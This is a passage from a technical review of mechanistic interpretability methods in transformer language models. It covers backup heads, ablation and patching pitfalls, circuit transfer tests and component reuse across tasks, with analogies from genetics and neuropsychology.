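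Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer, which contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer but lowered it less after the ablation.

The second kind of compensation is easy to mistake for repair. Suppose a head adds 4 points to an answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, for a net gain of 2. Ablating the head removes the 4 points, but the neuron also stops subtracting its 2. The answer therefore loses only 2 points, half of the head's direct effect, even though nothing has taken over the head's function.

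Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is a response of this kind, already present in the undamaged model. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed the signal in those neurons by measured amounts. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 left the signal as it was, 0 removed the difference between true and false, and −1 reversed it. Between these limits, the contribution $E$ of a later part roughly followed a straight line:

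$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $b$ is what the part contributes at a neutral dose and $\gamma$ is the slope. A part with a negative slope contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the name-completion task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

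A straight line suggests that backups do not switch on at a particular level of damage, but they could still take over a job. A head with $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.4$ contributes 0.6 in the undamaged model and 1 when the signal is neutral, so it does supply more of the answer. Ahmad and colleagues also chose 81 parts whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold for networks in general.

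They were disputing an earlier study by Rushing and Nanda, which had concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has several causes. Other recent evidence also points to more than one cause. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Backup heads contributed more and more, while the heads that suppress copying steadily lost effect. The study then removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to certain later heads. The backup heads' contribution no longer grew, and the suppressing heads became more active, so the two groups respond differently to damage.

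### AND and OR arrangements

Backup heads resemble a logical OR, in which either of two parts is enough, while other parts of a circuit resemble an AND, in which both are needed. In the table, a part is marked 1 if it has its clean activation and 0 if it has a corrupted one. The last two columns show the output, where 1 is the right answer.

| Part A | Part B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
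| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising one part moves the circuit from the top row to a middle row, which changes the output only for AND. Denoising one part moves it from the bottom row to a middle row, which changes the output only for OR. Noising one part at a time therefore finds both parts of an AND but neither part of an OR, and denoising does the reverse.

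Subtracting the effect of denoising from the effect of noising gives 1 for AND and −1 for OR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this difference for single heads in GPT-2 small, comparing each head with the rest of the network. It was negative for a name mover and positive for an S-inhibition head. These signs are expected if other heads can replace the name mover but the S-inhibition head works only in combination with others. Noising underestimated the importance of the backup heads, while denoising showed almost no effect for the duplicate-token heads, which matter only when other heads are also working.

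Ablating one part at a time misses the same parts that noising misses. Ablating parts in pairs could help, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Even a set of three is too small to remove three name movers and eight backups together, which requires ablating 11 heads at once.

Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a set of heads already known to be important. They ablate each of the other heads twice, once with the known set intact and once with it removed, and rank them by how much more the output changes the second time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight backups, while the best method that relied only on the undamaged model scored 0.665. They also prove that no score based on each head separately in the undamaged model can tell a completely dormant backup from a head that does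 nothing.

The method did less well elsewhere. Gong and colleagues compared its rankings with a separate measure of how much repair each head did, in 12 cases covering four kinds of head. The correlation was positive in 11 of them, but averaged only 0.123.

### Redundant genes and synthetic lethality

Geneticists see the same pattern when two genes can do the same job. An organism may survive losing either gene alone but die if it loses both. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality, with "synthetic" in its old sense of "put together". It differs from second-site noncomplementation, in which the organism still has one working copy of each gene.

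Some cancer drugs exploit synthetic lethality. Tumour cells that lack a working *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* gene are poor at repairing one kind of DNA damage, but they survive. Drugs that block the enzyme PARP interfere with another kind of repair, and most healthy cells can tolerate this. Tumour cells with both problems tend to die. *BRCA1* and PARP do different work, so synthetic lethality shows that one part can make up for the loss of another, but not that the two work alike. The same caution applies to the eight backup heads, which behave in different ways.

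Redundant genes arise over many generations, and a cell needs time to adjust to the loss of a gene by making more of another protein. GPT-2 small compensates within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Later heads receive a different residual stream and respond to it, without any change to the model's weights.

However, researchers can block this response in a model, which is rarely possible in a living cell. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight known backups at their outputs from the undamaged model. The score fell by a further 0.57 points, which is good evidence that the backups' response was preserving the answer.

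### Adding up separate lesions

When a researcher combines lesions, the total damage helps distinguish the arrangements. The table gives the loss of output in each case, including for an additive arrangement in which each part supplies half of the answer.

| Arrangement | A lost | B lost | Both lost | Joint loss divided by sum of separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
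| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) calculated this ratio for Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The parts were features, directions that a second network had extracted from Geneformer's activations. Kendiukhov took eight sets of three features, ablated the features in each set singly and in every combination, and measured the effects on features in a late layer. In seven of the sets, all three features belonged to the same biological process, such as cell division.

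The ratio averaged about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for sets of three. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate ones in only seven of 5,000 measurements. Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy, which may well be right in the sense that the features carry overlapping information. But backups and synthetic lethality produce the opposite pattern, with ratios above 1, because each loss has so little effect on its own.

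The three features in each set also came from layers 0, 5 and 11. If one feature passes its signal to the next, ablating the first removes much of what the second would have carried, so the ratio falls below 1 even if the network has no spare capacity. The one set that mixed two biological processes had a ratio of 0.56, about as low as the others. The low ratio may therefore have little to do with features sharing a process, although a single set is weak evidence.

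Measuring every part separately can also fail to reveal which parts are enough together. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied flyvis, an artificial network with wiring copied from a fruit fly's visual system. The network has 604 adjustable connections between cell types. Dhawan ablated each connection in turn in ten trained versions of the network, and ranked the connections individually by measured effect rather than by an approximation.

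Dhawan then kept only the highest-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and tested whether the network still responded correctly to at least six of eight moving patterns. Passing this test required a median of 320 connections, more than half of the total. Dhawan also tried building a set by repeatedly adding whichever connection helped most, up to a limit of 60, but this failed in all ten networks. A smaller sufficient set may exist, but neither method found one.

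A gentler form of ablation gave promising results but did not solve the problem. When Dhawan replaced the other connections' signals with their averages for the same moving pattern, sets with a median of 4.5 connections passed in 16 of 20 cases. But only three of those sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The averages still carried information about the pattern, which the network used to give the right response.

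### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Activation patching can produce a false recovery too. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe one that can occur when a researcher patches a single direction instead of a whole component. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations for two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

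$$x_B' = x_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the positions of the two activations along $v$.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but no later component uses it. The second is zero for both prompts, but later components would respond if it changed. Let $x_A = (1, 0)$ and $x_B = (-1, 0)$, and let $v$ be the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds $(1, 1)$ to $x_B$ and gives $(0, 1)$. The second number is now 1 instead of 0, so the output changes.

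The patch has taken a difference between the prompts that the network ignores and used it to switch on a pathway that neither prompt normally activates. Patching either number alone would have no effect, because nothing uses the first number, and the second is the same for both prompts.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small. They swapped the order of the two names in the prompt and searched one MLP block for a direction that carried the position of the repeated name. Patching the best direction reduced the model's preference for the original answer by 46.7%. Patching the entire block, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect later components, the reduction was only 13.5%.

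A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after they removed the corresponding part. Patching single directions is therefore not always misleading. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute whether the MLP result should count as an illusion.

Such a patch could also produce a misleading rescue in a damaged model. Suppose fine-tuning has stopped a model from refusing fraud requests, and a researcher restores the refusals by patching in a direction found with weapons requests. The patch may have caused these refusals through a pathway that neither kind of refusal normally uses, so the rescue alone doesn't show that both kinds use that direction. The researcher should also patch the whole component, and check that the direction still restores the refusals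 after removing the part of it that has no effect on later components.

### Controls for compensation and false rescue

If fraud refusals survive removing a head that weapons refusals depend on, the head may still contribute to both. The researcher should look for parts whose ablation matters more once the head is removed, then either remove them too or hold them at their normal outputs. If fraud refusals then fail, a backup may have hidden the head's role.

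But removing more parts does more damage of every kind, so the combined lesion should be compared with random lesions that remove the same number of parts and have a similar effect. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage caused by removing them, and in how much their removal changed the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, their score for finding the backups fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

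Random sets can also be too easy to beat. Dhawan kept only the cell types that biologists associate with motion vision, and in 35 of 50 networks this set beat all 20 random sets of the same size. But nearly all the random sets scored zero, and the biologists' set met the full standard in only four networks.

The size of the lesion also matters, and the usual methods do not control it. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 4 for a matching false one, so that each is 1 away from the neutral value of 5. Setting the neuron to zero moves it 5 below neutral, which produces a signal for "false" five times as strong as normal, even when the statement is true. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing the value with an average can cause similar problems when the two values are close together. Testing several values between the clean and corrupted ones would show whether a refusal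 weakens steadily or fails suddenly, and whether other parts of the network respond as it does.

The researcher should also patch in both directions, noising and denoising. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the connections in a circuit by comparing the two results. Connections that appear only under noising belong to an AND arrangement, those that appear only under denoising belong to an OR, and those that appear under both are additive. This works only if the two tests are equally sensitive. If noising is more sensitive, it will detect weak additive connections that denoising misses, and the researcher will mistake them for parts of an AND.

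The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how closely noising and denoising agree. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the corrupted prompt by swapping the two names, the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.919. When they used three unrelated names instead, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

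## Different circuits for the same job: copying common and rare words

When a researcher damages a network, backup heads can take over and hide a mechanism. Researchers can also be misled when the network is undamaged, because two searches for the circuit behind one behaviour may find different circuits. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* using a simple task, copying a word. They asked whether language models copy common and rare words by the same mechanism.

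Each of their prompts has five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractor words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word, which is the kind of copying that induction heads do. Four sets of prompts each draw their words from a different frequency band. Words in the lowest band appear about 1.3 to 4.5 times per million tokens of the models' training text, and words in the highest band about 54 to 186 times. The researchers used only whole lowercase words and matched their lengths across the bands. A fifth set, the control, mixes words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency.

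They tested five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models copied at least 92.9% of the words correctly in every band. The smallest copied only 30% correctly in the lowest band and 67% in the highest, so its results are harder to interpret.

The researchers found the circuits with an automated method called ACDC, which tests the connections (edges) between a model's components one at a time. It replaces the signal on an edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, which has random words in place of the five repeated ones. If the output barely changes, ACDC deletes the edge. In Pythia-1.4B, between about 2,000 and 2,600 of the network's 80,581 edges remained. The researchers ran three searches for each set of prompts in each model, using new words each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

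### Comparing edges, outputs and activations

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to measure how many edges they share. Makou and colleagues divided the number of shared edges by the total number of distinct edges in the two circuits, which gives a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands scored only 0.37 on average, and circuits for rarer words were larger. Someone who had run one search per band would have had good reason to report separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

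But repeated searches on the same band scored only 0.39. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models, so the band does affect which edges survive, but most of the variation has other causes. When several routes can carry the same signal, ACDC deletes some and keeps others, and a small change in the words can change which ones it keeps.

The functional comparison is a transfer test, in which the researchers keep only the edges found with one band and test the model on words from another. The activations come from the new prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower bands copied 92.1% of words from the two higher ones, while circuits from the higher bands copied only 71.7% of words from the lower ones. The circuits for rarer words may transfer better simply because they are larger and contain most of the others' edges, so this asymmetry is not clear evidence of specialisation.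 When the researchers repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

They then tested the edges that seemed most specialised. They started from a universal core, the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of prompts, and added the edges that appeared in only one. Their measure was

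$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other sets}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the edges' own set}}$$

A transfer efficiency of 100% means that the added edges help with all words equally, and a value near 0% means that they help only with their own set of words. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own set and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

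So the "specialised" edges help with copying in general, and they are also replaceable. About nine in ten of them appeared in only one of the three searches for their own band. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five circuits closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit, so the specialised edges could add almost nothing. This redundancy resembles the OR arrangement of backup heads.

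A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained for each band's own words. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their method of replacing activations, because it disappeared when they set the removed edges to zero instead. This is weak evidence in the three largest models, because zeroing the edges reduced accuracy almost to nothing on all words. Pythia-160M provides better evidence, because the added edges still gained 12.7 points with zeroing, and the gain was the same on their own band's words as on the others.

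For the representational comparison, the researchers copied the residual stream activations at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, then checked whether the model gave the first prompt's target word. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 points. Copying the activations in the first three layers never produced the first prompt's target word, so swaps did not succeed automatically.

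However, the swaps worked best in late layers, such as the last layer of Pythia-410M. By then the stream probably contains the answer, so two different mechanisms that both write the answer there might pass this test equally well. The swaps are good evidence that common and rare words end up in the same format, but weaker evidence that the same mechanism handles both.

Common and rare words did differ in one way. Researchers can convert the residual stream after each layer into a provisional prediction, and these predictions settled later for rare words. The delay was about 6% of the network's depth in the smallest model and 29% in Pythia-1.4B, or roughly seven of its 24 layers. Makou and colleagues treat this as a difference in timing within one circuit, though they could not find its cause.

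### Why counting whole components inflated the scores

Researchers can test a circuit at two levels of detail. In edge-level evaluation, they keep only the edges that the search selected. In source-level evaluation, they keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head sends its output to 200 later components and the search selected three of those edges, edge-level evaluation keeps the three and source-level evaluation keeps all 200.

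In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core copied about 12% of the words correctly at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a rise of 85 points. In the smallest model the rise was 22 points. The source level added edges, including many that the search had rejected, and these made an incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. If two circuits contain different edges from the same heads, restoring all of those heads' edges makes the circuits nearly identical. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components, so a claim that one circuit works for two behaviours may depend on connections in neither circuit diagram.

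### A task with two mechanisms

High transfer efficiency would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism if the test could not detect separate ones. Makou and colleagues therefore needed a positive control, a case already known to involve two mechanisms. A geneticist could check a complementation test in the same way by crossing two mutants known to have defects in different genes.

They trained ten small transformers on prompts made up of one of two cues, six random symbols, and a query that repeated one of the six. After one cue, the model had to find the query's earlier appearance and copy the symbol that came next. After the other cue, it had to ignore the six symbols and answer from a fixed table memorised during training.

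Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers used ablation to check that the rules depended on different parts of the model. In one model, ablating the attention heads in three of the four layers cut accuracy on the copying rule from 100% to 0% and left accuracy on the memorised rule at 100%. Ablating the MLP blocks in those layers cut accuracy on the memorised rule to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six models passed, and the researchers ran the same searches and transfer tests on them as on Pythia.

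| | Common and rare words, five Pythia models | Two rules, six small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap, repeated searches on one condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Edge overlap, different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency between conditions | 81% to 97% | −6% |

All six models met criteria the researchers had set in advance, including a transfer efficiency below 50%. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the transfer test can detect two mechanisms when they are as separate as these.

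That case is easy, though, because one rule depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. The researchers excluded the seventh model because its memorised rule also used attention, but such a model, with partly shared parts, would have been a harder and more informative test. The control also covered only the structural and transfer tests, so it is unclear whether swapping the residual stream would have revealed the two rules.

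The study could also have missed small differences. Makou and colleagues estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, but this estimate is approximate because their comparisons were not fully independent. They could also have missed specialisation at a finer level than edges. If common and rare words use the same edge at different positions in the prompt, or different features inside the same head, the circuits would still transfer. They varied only word frequency, in one family of models, on two simple tasks.

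### Circuits that failed to transfer

Results on other tasks are less clear. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several variants of each of four tasks. For example, a name-completion prompt might mention two or three people, and a question about objects in boxes might concern the first or eighth object listed. In GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on the others.

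They scored each circuit by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's activation replaced by one from a different prompt. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), which also tests circuits on tasks they did not come from, warns that scores can be inflated when the baseline difference is small.

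Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure when the borrowed circuit scored worse than the variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. The table shows how many pairs of variants had each result.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
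| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Continuing a repeated sequence is the task most like copying a word, and every pair in that task transferred both ways, so the two studies agree on that point.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, and Rai and colleagues offer two explanations. One mechanism may contain the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three, which makes sense if adding three numbers takes the same steps plus some extra ones. Or the mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap. If the shared part accounts for most of the performance on one variant but only some of it on the other,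 a circuit could transfer in one direction and not the other.

By this standard, Pythia-1.4B's circuits for common and rare words might well have counted as one-way transfer, with 92.1% in one direction and 71.7% in the other. Makou and colleagues concluded that there was a single mechanism because they then tested the specialised edges separately. The same test could help explain the 86 one-way pairs. Circuit size is a less likely explanation for these pairs, since Rai and colleagues compared circuits with the same share of the model's edges.

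Edge overlap would not have sorted the pairs correctly by how they transferred. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Overlap can be more informative within a single task. In Qwen, on questions about boxes, it fell from at least 0.60 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 between the first and the eighth. Transfer also weakened with distance, and the circuit for the first object scored 0.93 on its own questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

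Rai and colleagues also found that one circuit can reproduce two behaviours that don't share a mechanism. In Llama, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. But when they searched on an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Most of its edges belonged to one of the separate circuits but not both, so the search apparently combined two mechanisms. A circuit found with a mixture of weapons and fraud requests could likewise reproduce both refusals even if they relied on separate mechanisms.

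They therefore suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then searching for a circuit within each group. This grouping mostly separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits then worked on clearly different variants, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

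### Several explanations that fit equally well

Transfer tests can show that two circuits are interchangeable, but not that either one is the only correct account of the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to test nearly every possible account. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

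The researchers found 85 different circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and used causal abstraction to match them to parts of the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto the network.

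When the researchers widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that wider networks had more equivalent circuits and that simpler tasks left a single causal pathway with many redundant circuits.

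Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may be acceptable if each helps to predict or control the network. Having several is more of a problem when testing whether two behaviours share a mechanism, because with hundreds of valid interpretations for each behaviour, a researcher could probably find one pair that matches and another that doesn't.

These were toy networks, but larger ones also have multiple circuits for the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for name-completion circuits and penalised each new search for reusing edges from earlier ones. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that had only 96 edges in common. Each circuit gave the correct name every time with all other edges set to zero. Only 11 edges appeared in every one of 20 searches.

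Chen and colleagues describe such circuits as competing mechanisms that, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal operation. But one of their results makes it doubtful that the circuits are independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit left more than 90% of the second in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. If the second circuit were independent, the model should have kept working, unless the 96 edges the circuits share were essential or the remaining edges interfered.

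### When transfer succeeds for the wrong reason

A part can also transfer because it does something too general to be interesting. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. A set chosen this way also transferred to ten new questions, where zeroing it reduced the lead by 24%.

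But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because the neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on that constant signal, but the signal apparently carried no information about any particular city. Makou and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their corrupted prompts differ from the originals only in the repeated words, and patching traces only such differences.

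A transfer test on refusals would need similar care. The researcher could search for one circuit with weapons requests and another with fraud requests, using closely matched harmless requests as the corrupted prompts, and then test each circuit on the other subject at the edge level. Repeating both searches would show how much the circuits vary by chance. The positive control could be two behaviours of the same model that ablation has already shown to depend on different parts. If the test separates those behaviours, refusal circuits that transfer in both directions would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than any resemblance between their diagrams.

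## Shared parts in unrelated tasks

A transfer test can show that two circuits do the same job even though their diagrams differ. Conversely, a researcher who finds the same parts in two circuits may wrongly infer a shared mechanism when the model uses those parts for nearly everything it does.

### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared name completion with a task about coloured objects. Each coloured-objects prompt lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The researchers traced the circuit for each task in GPT-2 Medium backwards from the output, looking only at attention heads. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both.

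The shared heads detect repeated words and copy the answer. The name-completion circuit also has three inhibition heads and a negative mover, which steer the model away from the wrong name. The coloured-objects circuit instead has three heads that pass on which object the question is about.

GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The copying heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the name-completion circuit predicts. This result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap, because it tests what the heads do. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, since the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress.

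They also examined two less similar tasks, predicting a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital. Only 17% to 25% of the parts in those circuits also belonged to the name-completion or coloured-objects circuits. These figures include MLP blocks and the 78% figure doesn't, so they are only roughly comparable. The overlap between name completion and coloured objects shrank in larger models. These two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the name-completion heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as copying heads on both tasks.

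### Ablating one task's circuit during another

Overlap alone can't distinguish an algorithm that two tasks share from machinery that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore tested whether a task's circuit matters more to that task than to others. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", name completion, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The study used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, all with about 4 billion parameters or fewer.

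For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much patching each component would change the answer, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit, $S$, consisted of the components that made the cut in at least half of the examples. If $C_i$ is the set for example $i$, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_i \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

This is the average share of an example's set that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated each of the six circuits in turn. If $D_A(S_B)$ is the accuracy lost on task A after ablating the circuit for task B, then

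$$\text{specificity gap} = D_A(S_A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} D_A(S_B)$$

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Both measurements were made with whole components, then repeated with individual MLP neurons.

| | Whole components | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

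For most tasks, ablating the component circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. These circuits were good by the usual standard, but they were hardly specific to their tasks.

Li and Subramani then divided the components that appeared in every example of a task into those that two tasks shared and those that only one task used. In five of the six tasks, losing the shared components did the most damage, and losing the exclusive ones generally harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception. Its exclusive components accounted for 95% of its accuracy but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks, so the method can find task-specific components when they exist.

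Some of the overlap was almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. The top 10% is about 24 components, and nearly all of them were MLP blocks. In the Gemma models, the overlap between two tasks' circuits was never below 0.62, and it reached 1 for logical expressions and name completion. Someone who had studied only those two tasks might have reported that the model uses the same mechanism to evaluate logic and choose names.

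In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Each circuit contained about 16 to 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. If each circuit's blocks had been chosen at random, only three or four would have been in all six, so the model does depend on particular blocks for all these tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks store knowledge or convert tokens into a usable form, but they did not test this.

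The other three shared components were attention heads. One sent 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text, which often means a head is doing little. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt. It attended to digits during addition and names during name completion, so it seems to pick out whatever the question is about.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found a similar "MLP backbone" in five models, including Gemma 2 2B, which Li and Subramani also used. The circuits for all ten main tasks included every MLP block. But the study compared edges instead of components, and the median overlap between tasks was only 0.11. Excluding the backbone removed at least half of each circuit but lowered the median overlap only to 0.10. Name completion, coloured objects and a task about objects in boxes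 overlapped by 0.27 on average. This supports the claim that the first two are related, and the comparison with other tasks is fairer than in the original study.

### Housekeeping genes

Cells have parts like this too. Housekeeping genes are those that nearly every cell needs, such as the genes for releasing energy from sugar or for building ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. A fruit fly with only one working copy of certain ribosomal genes develops slowly and has short, thin bristles. Slow protein production causes both defects. It harms many other traits too, but these two are easy to see, so finding them together isn't evidence of a special mechanism that both shapes bristles and times development.

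An MLP block that every task needs is much like a housekeeping gene. If ablating such a block stops a model from refusing both weapons requests and fraud requests, the researcher should check whether the model can still add numbers and name capital cities. A complementation test would not show whether unrelated tasks also need the block. Two lesions in the block would correctly fail to complement, because they damage the same part, but that part might have no particular connection with refusal.

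### Why neurons look more specific

A single MLP block contains thousands of neurons. If addition uses one group of neurons and name completion uses another in the same block, the two tasks share the block but none of its neurons. Ablating the block removes both groups, while ablating one group can leave the other task unharmed. The models Li and Subramani studied have 234 to 1,188 components but about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons, so their neuron circuits could separate tasks that the component circuits could not.

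The neuron circuits were also small, averaging about 1% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B. Two random sets of that size would barely overlap, so the ablations are better evidence of specificity than the low overlap.

But a neuron circuit can be specific to a task without containing the computation that solves it. Ablating the name-completion neurons left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with features extracted from Gemma 2 2B's activations. Ablating the 256 features common to most name-completion examples left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own top features made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the prompt's template and that the features that select the name vary between examples.

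Refusals could follow the same pattern. The neurons common to weapons requests might represent the subject of weapons, and those common to fraud requests might represent money or identity documents. The two sets would then look separate even if the same neurons triggered refusal in both cases.

### Single and double dissociation

Damage to the language areas of the brain can severely impair a person's speech and leave logical reasoning intact. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It suggests that language and reasoning depend on different areas, but language might also just be more easily disrupted. A double dissociation requires another injury that impairs reasoning and spares language. Both results together can't be explained by one ability being more easily disrupted than the other.

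*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for double dissociations in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used 46 tasks in four domains, which neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning, and nine social reasoning.

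For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed slightly but had different answers, and selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The overlap in selected neurons averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four domains.

They then ablated the neurons found with one task while the model did another, setting each neuron to the value it would have had for the altered version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. The table gives these losses by domain.

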